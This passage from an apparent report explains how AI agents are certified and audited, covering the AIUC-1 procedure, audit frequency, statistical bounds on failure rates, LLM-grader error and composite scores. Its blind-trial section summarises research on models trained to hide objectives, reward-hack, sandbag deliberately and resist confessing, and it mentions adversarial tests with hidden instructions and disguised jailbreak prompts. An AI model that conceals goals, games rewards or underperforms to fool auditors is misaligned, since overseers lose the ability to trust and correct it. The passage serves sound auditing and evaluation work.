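Many schemes therefore also call for reassessment after certain events. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* combine an independent audit at least every 12 months with further assessments after significant changes. Deciding which changes are significant is difficult. In its July 2026 *Response to Consultation*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies AI agents, proposed a list to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The list includes changes to the model or its safety settings, the written instructions, data, tools, permissions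 and spending limits, memory, monitoring, and the kind of customers served. It also includes incidents and near misses.

AIUC prefers to retest only what a change could have affected, as long as the company can show that the rest is unaffected. If Larkfield raises its refund limit from $200 to $500, the auditor can repeat the refund tests and skip the return terms. A new model requires repeating every test. But a change triggers a retest only if someone notices and reports it. Anthropic's traffic adjustment in August 2025 was routine, and few companies would have reported it to an auditor.

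Monitoring can catch a fault even if nobody announces a change, but only after the fault has affected the first customers, and the audited company normally runs the monitoring itself. AIUC recommends keeping records of what the agent did, such as each call to the refund tool and each human approval, rather than relying on the model's written account of its reasoning, which may not match the steps it took. An outside auditor can then check whether the monitoring works, for example by staging a wrongful refund and timing how long the alarm takes to go off.

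### AIUC-1 step by step

AIUC launched its standard, AIUC-1, in 2025. It is the main working example of quarterly third-party testing. The release of 15 July 2026 contains 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. A vendor that wants a certificate goes through the following steps:

1. The vendor names the agent it wants to certify. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, advises companies with several agents to start with the riskiest.
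2. AIUC's staff compare the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard, then help the vendor fill the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the live system with adversarial conversations. It tries to make the agent invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a text.
4. An audit firm that AIUC has accredited reviews the evidence. Sensiba, one of these firms, says the review covers production code, configuration and logs.
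5. The audit firm sends its report to AIUC, which reviews the material and issues a certificate for twelve months.
6. AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months. After a year, the audit firm examines the controls again.

Sigman, who works for Schellman, the first AIUC-1 auditor, says the process usually takes four to eight weeks from the gap assessment to the end of the audit. A vendor can finish faster if it builds on a certified platform. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear describes how the Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified a voice agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, which supplied the platform and holds a certificate itself.

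The three-month rule applies to tests of six things: resistance to attacks, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's job, other risks the vendor has defined, invented facts, and tool calls. For Larkfield, wrongful refunds would come under tool calls and wrong return terms under invented facts. The requirements include no separate quarterly test for leaked personal details, though the tool-call tests include attempts to reach restricted information. They also include no quarterly test for help with cyberattacks or with biological and other weapons, for which the vendor may "implement or document" its guardrails.

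AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. Its first update of 2026 merged a requirement on approving system changes into one on accountability. Frequent revision lets AIUC add a new kind of attack within months, but it also makes an agent's July result harder to compare with its April result, because the test may have changed.

### How AIUC grades the results

Limebear says that the tests produce pass and fail rates for each category of risk, and that a vendor receives the certificate only "upon passing". The requirements for the quarterly tests include qualified testers, a defined scope and method, a record of the results, and deadlines for repairs, but no pass mark. An unofficial copy of one requirement and its evidence list, myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, marks the tests as mandatory and also gives no maximum failure rate for passing.

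A bad quarterly result therefore seems to lead to a repair with a deadline, and it is unclear how bad the result must be before AIUC withholds or withdraws a certificate. Under the standard, vendors also define their own risk categories and grade their severity, so two certified agents may have met quite different demands. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that banks should record the acceptance criterion for every test, but its own test requirements don't include one.

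ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories, while KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 for one of its own systems. Limebear does not say how many tests the ElevenLabs agents failed, but a buyer can ask. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, also advises asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Buyers should also check that the tested agent, tools and model version match what they plan to use, since AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and the vendor chooses what to submit.

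### AIUC's many roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps vendors prepare, runs the tests and issues the certificates. It also sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser cites the security writer Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit rating agencies, whose clients paid for the ratings that proved inflated in the 2008 financial crisis.

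AIUC's founders answer that the insurance makes them careful, because they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. How strong this argument is depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. If another insurer carried most of the risk and AIUC earned a commission on each policy, AIUC would gain from selling more policies but bear only part of the losses from claims.

The help with preparation is probably the weakest point, because when AIUC tests an agent whose gaps it has just helped to close, it is partly grading its own work. A vendor can't shop around for a lenient tester, as the factories in Gujarat did with their auditors, but it does choose its own audit firm and could pick a lenient one.

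AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods "can itself become a source of correlated false confidence". AIUC could address this without a new standard by letting other laboratories run the quarterly tests, or by having one repeat a random sample of them, because the current one requires only that "expert third parties" do the tests.

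### The offering with the accountants

Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that AIUC announced a joint certification with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) on 19 October 2026. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), the certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's established report on how a service company protects data.

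SOC 2 and AIUC-1 cover different things. A SOC 2 auditor could find that Larkfield's vendor encrypts its customer files and removes former employees' passwords without learning whether the agent can be talked into a refund. SOC 2 reports are usually annual, so if the AIUC-1 half keeps its normal schedule, buyers would get a yearly review of the company and quarterly tests of the agent.

The AICPA has far more experience than AIUC in setting rules for auditors, which may make the certificate more credible, but this does not automatically separate AIUC's roles. SOC 2 also has a problem with auditor selection. Zeltser notes that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have already hurt SOC 2's reputation.

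### How long a fault goes unnoticed

A calculation shows how audit frequency trades off against depth. Suppose an auditor visits every *T* months and, on each visit, has a chance *s* (the test sensitivity) of finding a particular fault if it is present.

A fault can appear at any point between two visits, so on average it waits half a cycle, *T*/2, for the next one. If the auditor misses it, it remains for another full cycle. When every visit is an independent chance, the auditor misses the fault (1 − *s*)/*s* times on average before finding it. The expected time from the fault's appearance to its discovery is then:

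*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *s*)/*s*

A thorough annual audit can find a fault sooner than a quick quarterly one. If the quarterly audit finds the fault one time in five, the wait for the first audit averages 1.5 months, and an average of four misses adds 12 months, for a total of 13.5. If the annual audit finds it four times in five, the wait for the first audit averages 6 months, but misses add an average of only 3 more, for a total of 9.

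| Schedule | Chance of finding the fault per visit | Expected time to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | 80% | 9 months |
| Quarterly | 20% | 13.5 months |
| Quarterly | 29% | about 9 months |
| Quarterly | 50% | 4.5 months |
| Quarterly | 80% | 2.25 months |

These sensitivities are illustrative, but under them a quarterly test breaks even with the annual audit if it finds the fault about 29% of the time, compared with the annual audit's 80%. Scripted conversations could well do that for wrongful refunds, which show up in the payment log. They would probably fall short for a fault that only a skilled attacker can bring out, or for an undocumented staff habit.

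The formula also assumes that the fault stays until an auditor finds it. OpenAI's flattering update was in full use for about three days. Even a perfect test, run once a quarter on a random date, would have had only about a 3% chance of catching it. Faults this short can realistically be caught only by monitoring or by tests before release.

### What happens when the auditor reuses the tests

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Larkfield's agent may be too generous to customers who threaten a bad review. If no test conversation contains such a threat, the auditor won't discover this by running the same set every quarter.

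If each quarterly test has a 20% chance of finding a fault, four tests with fresh cases have a 59% chance of finding it within a year. If the cases are identical each time, the chance may stay close to 20%. It rises somewhat because language models can answer the same question differently, so a second run can expose a fault that the first one missed. The vendor may also learn the cases from earlier reports and fix only those. Its results would then improve each quarter while customers saw little difference.

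Old test cases are still the best way to detect drift. If the agent passed 490 of 500 conversations in March and passes 460 of the same 500 in June, something has probably changed. If the June conversations were new, the score might have dropped only because they were harder. An auditor can keep half of the cases fixed and secret for comparison and replace the other half with new ones. This would also reduce the effect of AIUC's quarterly revisions.

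A quarterly test and an annual audit work better together than either does alone. Suppose the 20% test never changes and always catches the same fifth of faults, while the annual audit has its usual 80% chance of catching each of the others. Faults are then found after 7.5 months on average, compared with 9 for the annual audit alone. If the quarterly auditor uses fresh cases each time, with an independent 20% chance of catching any fault, the average drops to a little under 6 months.

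### What belongs in a quarterly cycle

Quarterly audits are best suited to tests of behavior that a machine can largely run and score, such as whether Larkfield's agent pays out wrongful refunds, misstates the return terms or reveals an address. With little extra work, the auditor can also compare the current model, instructions and refund limit with those of the last round, read the list of incidents, and check whether the vendor has finished the repairs it promised. At least some of the tests should be unannounced so that the vendor can't prepare for them.

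Policies, staff training and plans for handling a breach change slowly, and reviewing them and holding interviews takes people's time, so once a year is enough unless something goes wrong. AIUC-1 divides the work roughly this way. Its whole process takes four to eight weeks, or about a third to three-fifths of a quarter, so repeating it every quarter would be close to permanent auditing. Slow expert work, such as a long search for new ways to attack the agent, also fits better into the annual audit.

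Testing of a new model, a new tool or a higher spending limit shouldn't wait for the next scheduled audit. Under AIUC-1, the vendor tests such changes internally before release, but the outside tester may not see them for up to three months. That delay may be acceptable for an agent with a $500 refund limit, but an agent that can move large sums or delete records needs an outside test before the change goes live.

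For frontier developers, a full quarterly audit is impractical at present. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, almost a full quarter, to examine one question. Even the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year if repeated quarterly. These developers could still give outside evaluators a fixed set of tests to run every quarter and at each major release, with the annual audit covering how the company makes its decisions.

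## Testing the system and estimating its failure rate

In a quarterly test, an auditor might find that Larkfield's agent granted wrongful refunds in 3% of conversations. To get that figure, the auditor writes test cases, runs them on one version of the agent, grades the responses and calculates a rate. Choices along the way can change the result severalfold, and there is little official guidance on them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a US government request for comments on a draft guide, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, left hostile testing and the testing of agents out of its best-practice document, though Larkfield's auditor has to do both.

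### One test round

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, uses a simple procedure for chatbots. It submits each prompt to the system, a language model labels the response "violating" or "non-violating", and the share of violating responses is the failure rate. An agent that can spend money needs more preparation. For wrongful refunds, a round could go as follows:

1. The auditor lists ways in which a customer might get money the shop doesn't owe, such as claiming that a parcel never arrived or threatening a bad review. For each case, the auditor writes down what the agent should do under the shop's policy.
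2. The auditor records the model version, instructions, tools and refund limit, and the vendor agrees to leave them alone until the round is over.
3. A second language model plays the customer, since each message depends on the agent's last reply. Every conversation starts from a fresh test account.
4. The auditor checks the payment log for refunds and grades how serious each failure was.
5. The auditor divides the failures by the number of conversations and calculates how far the true rate could lie from the result.

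The people who write the cases can bias the result without meaning to. If they try ideas on the agent and keep the ones that make it fail, the measured failure rate goes up. Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data and tests, says that as a precaution its testers wrote 91.5% of their prompts without aiming at any particular model, and a colleague who had seen no responses chose the final set and removed duplicates.

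The auditor should record the tested version in the report as well as in the audit files. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically if any of those conditions changes.

The same test can also give a different result on a second run. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When No Benchmark Exists* with SimpleAudit, a tool they built at the Norwegian research institute Simula. One language model probes the system under test, and another grades the conversations to produce a score from 0 to 100. For models with their safety training intact, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs. The average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away, but this understates the variation because the nine runs were among the ten. If runs vary independently, even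 a ten-run average is typically almost 3 points away from the average of unlimited runs.

An auditor can reduce this noise by running each case several times and averaging the results. Turning down the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are, would also reduce it, but Miller (2024) advises against this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* because it changes the behavior being tested.

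### Hostile customers and ordinary ones

The 3% describes conversations that the auditor designed to tempt the agent, while most real customers just want to know where their sofa is. Suppose 2% of real conversations involve someone fishing for an undeserved refund. The agent gives in to 3% of these and makes a mistake in 0.1% of the others. The rate across all conversations is then:

0.02 × 3% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.16%

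This is about a nineteenth of the test result, and both figures are useful. Larkfield can estimate its losses from the 0.16%. The 3% is a dishonest customer's chance of getting a refund in one attempt, and they may try again. Someone who opens twenty chats, each with an independent 3% chance, has a 46% chance of at least one refund. The share of dishonest customers could also rise suddenly if somebody posts a working trick online. An auditor should therefore report the two rates separately and, where the shop keeps logs, sample the ordinary cases at random from those logs.

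AI systems can score much worse on hostile prompts than on plain ones. MLCommons tested 39 text models on 1,200 prompts, first as written and then disguised with role-play, encodings and similar tricks. On the disguised prompts, 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade, and the average safety score fell by about 20%.

Hostile testing doesn't always produce the highest risk ratings. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), tested three applications with a short list of fixed prompts, with testers who tried to break them, and with people using them normally. On a risk scale from 0 to 10, annotators rated a meal planner 6.30 for the fixed prompts, 3.74 for the hostile testers and 3.56 for ordinary use. They rated an application meant to discuss television series without spoilers 2.29, 3.75 and 3.58. The meal planner's fixed prompts probably scored so high because there were only eight, so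 a few hard ones, such as those about a nut allergy, celiac disease and undercooked hamburgers, could dominate the result.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the auditor holds 300 conversations to see whether the agent gives out customers' addresses, and it never does. The true failure rate may still be above zero. An agent that leaks an address in 1% of such conversations would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of leaking none in 300. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. This limit is called the 95% upper confidence bound.

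For *n* cases without a failure, the bound is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. A good approximation is 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. The table adds the three results from Larkfield's earlier test.

| Failures | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0% | 1.0% |
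| 0 of 3,000 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 500 (leaked details) | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 15 of 500 (wrongful refunds) | 3% | 4.6% |
| 40 of 500 (wrong return terms) | 8% | 10.3% |

An auditor who wants to bound the failure rate at 1% needs 299 cases if none fail and 473 if one does. The auditor should choose the number of cases before testing, because adding more until the result looks good would invalidate the stated confidence level.

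A failure rate bound of 1% can still allow many leaks. If the agent handles 100,000 ordinary conversations a month, a random sample of 300 with no leaks is compatible with about 1,000 leaks a month, and a sample of 3,000 with no leaks is compatible with about 100. For rare and serious harms, conversation tests alone will seldom give a bound low enough to be reassuring.

Many reports use a simpler error bar based on the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate. With no failures, the formula gives an error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. For Larkfield's two leaks in 500, it gives a range from −0.15% to 0.95%, although a leak rate can't be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that error bars of this kind were too narrow. With 100 cases, the supposed 95% ranges contained the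 true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both available in standard software. The table uses the exact Clopper-Pearson method, whose intervals they consider wider than necessary, but in a safety test it is better to overstate the uncertainty than to understate it.

### Ten versions of the same story

These calculations assume that the conversations are independent. But suppose the auditor wrote 30 stories and had a language model reword each one ten times. An agent that handles one wording of a story correctly will probably handle the other nine correctly too. At worst, the 300 conversations provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%.

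Most cases fall somewhere between these extremes. If each story has *m* versions whose results have a correlation of *r*, then *n* conversations provide roughly as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, Larkfield's 300 conversations are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, which gives a bound of about 5% on the failure rate.

When several questions share a passage, the loss of precision varies a lot between tests. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, the correct standard error was just 10% larger. NIST has since tried generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method for grouped data, on results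 from 22 language models, and reports that this method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

If no conversation fails, however, the auditor has no data to estimate the correlation, so writing more stories is better than rewording the old ones. Rerunning the same story has a similar limit. In Miller's worked example, collecting four answers per question halves the variance of the score, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

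### Grading harm and severity

Auditors can check the payment log to see whether the agent paid a refund, without having to interpret the conversation. Other failures require judgment. For example, confirming to a stranger that someone has an account is less serious than revealing that person's home address, but in a plain count of failures the two count equally.

SimpleAudit's grading model gives each conversation a severity from 0 to 4, with 0 for the worst failures. The tool averages these grades and converts the average to a score out of 100. It also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios graded 0, because the average can be good despite a few terrible results. Larkfield's auditor could assign 0 to a response that reveals the full address and 3 to one that vaguely hints that an account exists. The auditor should write this scale before reading any responses, or the boundaries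 may shift toward the result somebody wants.

Auditors also have to decide whether useless help counts as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and classes scores of 3 or higher as harmful. A response could count as harmful on this scale even if its instructions would fail in practice, because the scale measures how readily a model complies with dangerous requests. An auditor also needs a specialist to judge whether the help would work.

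People find such grading difficult too. NIST asked annotators whether applications had broken their rules, and the annotators answered yes 185 times, no 445 times, and couldn't tell 111 times. In a smaller set of calibrated annotations, they answered yes 49 times and no 218 times. Of the definite answers, 29% were yes in the first set and 18% in the second.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

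Reading thousands of conversations is expensive, so auditors usually leave most of the grading to a language model. Suppose 1% of an agent's responses are truly harmful. The grader catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 10,000 responses, that gives:

| | Truly harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
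| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The grader gives a failure rate of about 2.9%, almost three times the true one, and more than two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. False alarms outnumber correct flags because the grader wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 acceptable responses, while the 90% of failures it catches come from only 100 responses.

An auditor who knows both error rates can undo the distortion. The method dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for failure rates:

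true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the example, this is (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%.

In practice the auditor has to estimate the grader's error rates from a sample that people have also labeled, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for this. Suppose people have labeled 100 harmful and 500 harmless responses, and the grader's error rates on them match those above. Their formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate of 0% to about 2.3%, even with 10,000 graded responses. Nearly all of this width comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, which is estimated from 10 mistakes in 500 responses. With 5,000 harmless labels, the interval narrows to between 0.4% and 1.6%.

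When harm is rare, it is often less work to have a person check every flagged response. Here, the person reads 288 responses and discards the false alarms, which leaves 90 confirmed failures. The auditor then only has to estimate how many failures the grader missed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader barely separates good responses from bad. If the grader flags half of the harmful responses and 40% of the harmless ones, the formula divides by the difference, 0.1, so a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

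A report of zero failures is especially likely to mislead. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concerns graders of agents that handle real transactions, and concludes that a grader's 0% gives no information about the true rate unless people have independently checked some of the conversations. The rule of three assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it flags none of 300 conversations, the rule puts an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. That bound rises to 1.1% if the grader catches 90% of failures, and to 5% if it catches only one in five.

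### How much the choice of grader matters

Two respectable graders can give very different compliance rates for the same responses. *MUSE* (2026) reports a check in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 graded the same 190 responses to harmful requests. GPT-4o classed 12.1% of them as compliance and GPT-5.2 only 4.7%, although they agreed on 83.7% of the responses.

Changing the grader can even reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack on two older Anthropic models. When a rule-based grader scored the results, the attack succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Haiku looked safer. With a ChatGPT grader, the rates were 64% and 36%, which made Sonnet look safer.

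Human labels show which grader is more accurate, but on hostile tests all of them can be unreliable. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labeled more than 6,400 responses that four models had given to harmful requests, many of them disguised. One automated grader had already flagged every response as harmful, but people agreed in only about 22% of cases. Four other graders then judged a selection that was half harmful and half harmless, and did little better than chance. Averaging several graders didn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

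These cases were difficult by design. Since the selection left out everything the first grader had passed, including most of the plain refusals, the same graders would be right more often across a whole test. A bigger concern for auditors is that the graders' accuracy changed with the attack and the model under test. The correction formula works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rate in the test as in the labeled sample. Error rates from last year's ordinary conversations may not hold for this quarter's hostile ones, so people should label some responses from every round.

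MLCommons deserves credit for publishing its grader's error rates, which few organizations do. The grader for its jailbreak benchmark has a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. If the second figure is the share of harmless responses that the grader flags as unsafe, a system that never misbehaved would appear to fail about 30% of the time. MLCommons considers these rates unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

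The Simula team's comparison is more encouraging about large graders. Gautam and colleagues ran eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios on models of several sizes, testing each model both in its normal version and with its tendency to refuse removed. They used GPT-5's grades as the reference. The smallest grader, with 4 billion parameters, gave a mild grade or a pass to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. Graders with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters did so in about 10% of such cases, while GPT-5 disagreed with itself in 4%. But GPT-5 is also a language model, and these figures don't show how often all the graders were wrong about the same case.

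The larger graders mostly agreed on which failures were critical, but their exact grades often differed by one step. Gautam and colleagues therefore advise users to compare two models under the same grader, so that much of its leniency or strictness cancels out. This suits a shop choosing between two agents, but it is less help to an auditor comparing one agent with a fixed pass mark, because the grader's leniency or strictness still affects that agent's score.

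The model that plays the customer also matters, and in comparisons it matters more than the grader. A weak one rarely provokes a failure, while a very strong one pushed even the safer models' scores toward zero, until the differences between them disappeared. In Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*, co-author Michael Riegler calls this a "Goldilocks problem". An auditor who upgrades the customer model or the grader between quarters should run both the old and new versions at least once, so that a change in the tools isn't mistaken for drift in the agent.

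### Blind trials of auditors

A failure rate covers only the faults that somebody thought to test for. To learn how often auditors find a fault they weren't told about, researchers plant one in a model and ask the auditors to look for it. The share of attempts that succeed is a direct estimate of test sensitivity.

In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers. Three teams discovered the objective. That is a good result, but four attempts on one model are weak evidence about audits in general. Even if each team counts as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

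In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made such trials repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right.

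With ordinary chat access, the agent found the planted behavior in 35.5% of its attempts. This rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. On the models with the most resistant training, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%. Tools that examined a model's internal workings helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools, partly because the agent struggled to turn noisy readings into a correct guess. The trial doesn't show that deep access is useless, because the agent had no company logs or staff to interview, and these are often the most informative part of such access.

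The averages hide large differences between faults. Using chat alone, the agent recognized models that withheld information to protect animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but it recognized models that gave in to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. When Sheshadri and colleagues added transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool, the count for models that gave in to users rose to 41, but the count for models that protected animals fell to 37, apparently because the agent relied on the transcripts and explored less. The agent missed one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 15 of 16 attempts. By the delay formula in the previous section, a quarterly test with a 22% chance of finding a fault takes about a year on average to find it, and one with a 1-in-16 chance takes nearly four years.

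Real audits could do better or worse than these figures. They could do better because a human team has weeks and can use stronger models than Haiku 4.5, whereas the agent stopped after writing 25,000 tokens. They could do worse because the agent knew that every model had a fault and was allowed ten guesses, while an auditor who gave Larkfield's vendor ten accusations, nine of them false, would soon be dismissed.

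Auditors risk accusing honest vendors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a trial at the UK AI Security Institute in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests and others were honest but had odd habits. The auditing team misjudged most of the models, accusing honest ones and missing one that was hiding its abilities. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a detection rate from one team and so few models. The models' makers had also set out to fool the team, which a careless vendor would not do.

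For ordinary agents, nobody has published a comparable sensitivity figure for a commercial audit firm. A certification body could produce one by mixing copies of agents with planted faults among clean ones in a normal quarterly round, as the researchers in Gujarat sent a second team to repeat the measurements. For example, one copy of Larkfield's agent might refund anyone who mentions a lawyer. The body would need a fair number of copies, because an auditor who finds six of ten planted faults could have a true sensitivity between 26% and 88%.

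## Combining results into one score

A test round gives the auditor a separate failure rate for each kind of fault. Larkfield may have to choose between two agents, each better than the other on some faults. The auditor can rank the agents by combining each one's failure rates into a composite score, but the ranking can depend on the formula used.

The standard method comes from the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, wrote the handbook with the European Commission for people who rank countries on qualities such as innovation. Most of it applies equally well to AI agents.

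Suppose an auditor scores two agents for Larkfield from 0 to 1 in five domains: customer data, refunds, return terms, resistance to hidden instructions, and abusive language. Agent A scores 0.30 for customer data and 0.95 in the other four domains. Agent B scores 0.80 in all five. The plain average is 0.82 for A and 0.80 for B, so a shop choosing by the average would buy A, even though it leaks customer data.

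### Defining the quality and choosing indicators

The auditor first has to decide what the score should measure. "Safety" at Larkfield could mean protecting customers or protecting the shop's money. Wrongful refunds hardly belong in a score for customer protection, since a customer who receives too much money isn't harmed, but they do belong in a score for protecting the shop's money. The OECD advises starting from what people want to know and only then looking at the available data. Auditors will be tempted to start with the data, because entries in a payment log are easy to count.

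The OECD also warns against mixing inputs with outputs. A country's research spending is an input to innovation, and its new products are an output. An index of innovation performance should count only the products, or products per unit of spending. For an AI agent, hours of staff training are an input and the leak rate is an output. If the auditor averages the two, a vendor can raise its score by training staff for more hours, even if its agent leaks just as often.

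Overlapping indicators cause a subtler problem. If the auditor scores "claimed the parcel never arrived" and "threatened a bad review" separately, and agents that fail one usually fail the other, wrongful refunds count almost twice. But a high correlation doesn't always mean that the auditor should drop one indicator. In the OECD's example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet they may describe different aspects of how firms adopt technology.

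### Putting the indicators on one scale

Subtracting each failure rate from 100, as in the first Larkfield example, treats a percentage point of leaked data as no worse than a percentage point of muddled answers. The auditor can instead choose, for each domain, a failure rate bad enough to score 0, and give a score of 1 for no failures. The scores of agents A and B come from such a scale:

| Domain | Failure rate that scores 0 | Agent A | Agent B |
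|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data | 2% | 1.4%, score 0.30 | 0.4%, score 0.80 |
| Each of the other four | 20% | 1%, score 0.95 | 4%, score 0.80 |

On the earlier scale, A would average 98.9 and B 96.7. A leaks data three and a half times as often as B, but that difference would barely affect the averages.

The averages on the new scale depend heavily on where the auditor puts the zero. If a leak rate of 5% scored 0, A's average would rise to 0.90 and B's to 0.82. If 1% scored 0, both agents would average 0.76. The auditor should therefore set and justify these points before seeing any results.

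Many country rankings use relative scales, which need no such decision. One common method gives the best performer in each domain a 1 and the worst a 0. With only two agents, A would score 1 in four domains and B in one, so they would average 0.80 and 0.20, even though B's results are respectable. Adding a third agent could also change these scores. Relative scales are adequate for ranking, but whether an agent reaches a pass mark shouldn't depend on which other agents the auditor tested.

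### Missing results

Suppose A's vendor refuses to provide the test accounts the auditor needs to check for leaks. If the auditor then leaves out customer data and averages the other four domains, A's score rises by 0.13 to 0.95.

The OECD distinguishes values missing by chance from values missing because of what they are, as when people with high incomes decline to report them. Most methods for filling gaps assume the first kind, and no statistical test can rule out the second, so the auditor has to ask why a result is missing. If a server failed on the day of the test, the gap is probably harmless and the auditor can repeat the test, but a refusal is more suspicious.

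When it is unclear why a score is missing, the auditor can report a range for the average. Agent A's average would be 0.76 if the missing score were 0 and 0.96 if it were 1. Agent B's average of 0.80 lies inside this range, so the auditor can't say which agent is better overall.

### What a weight means

Most composite scores give every indicator the same weight. The OECD points out that equal weighting is still a choice and can hide a lack of evidence or agreement about what matters.

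Equal weights imply a trade-off that few people would choose on purpose. A loss of 0.10 for customer data cancels a gain of 0.10 for return terms. On Larkfield's scales, those changes correspond to 0.2 percentage points of leaks and 2 percentage points of wrong return terms, so in 500 conversations, ten fewer wrong answers offset one extra leak. Weights in an average determine how much of one failure offsets another, though people tend to think of them as measures of importance.

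The auditor can ask Larkfield how many wrong answers about returns the shop would accept to prevent one leak of customer data. If it would accept a hundred, customer data needs ten times the weight of return terms. If it says that no number would be too many, no weight can express its view, and it needs a different rule.

The OECD describes several ways to collect such judgments. In one, each expert distributes 100 points among the indicators and the organizers average the results. This works for up to about ten or twelve indicators; with more, people become inconsistent. Experts may also give points to whatever seems most neglected at the moment, which isn't necessarily what matters most. In another method, people compare indicators two at a time, which exposes contradictions but takes many more questions.

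Statistical methods can derive weights from the data alone. They are risky for safety scores because some of them give little weight to an indicator that correlates weakly with the others. An agent's leak rate could easily be such an indicator, even though it may be the one customers care about most.

A modest change in weights reverses the order of agents A and B. If customer data counts for 30% instead of 20%, and the other domains share the rest equally, A's average falls to about 0.76 while B's stays at 0.80. The two averages are equal when customer data counts for about 23%. An auditor can report how fragile a result is by trying many weightings. If every way of dividing 100% among the five domains is equally likely, A scores higher in only about 65% of them.

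The OECD ran a similar check on an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. South Korea came fifth with equal weights and second with weights from paired comparisons, while Singapore ranged from sixth to twelfth across five weighting methods. Finland came first or tied for first under all five. Some conclusions can therefore hold even when people disagree about the weights, but readers can't tell which ones unless someone runs the check.

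### Choosing the aggregation rule

Compensation allows agent A to make up for its leaks with good results elsewhere. A plain average sets no limit on this. The OECD gives the example of two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on all four. Both average 6, although life in them would be very different.

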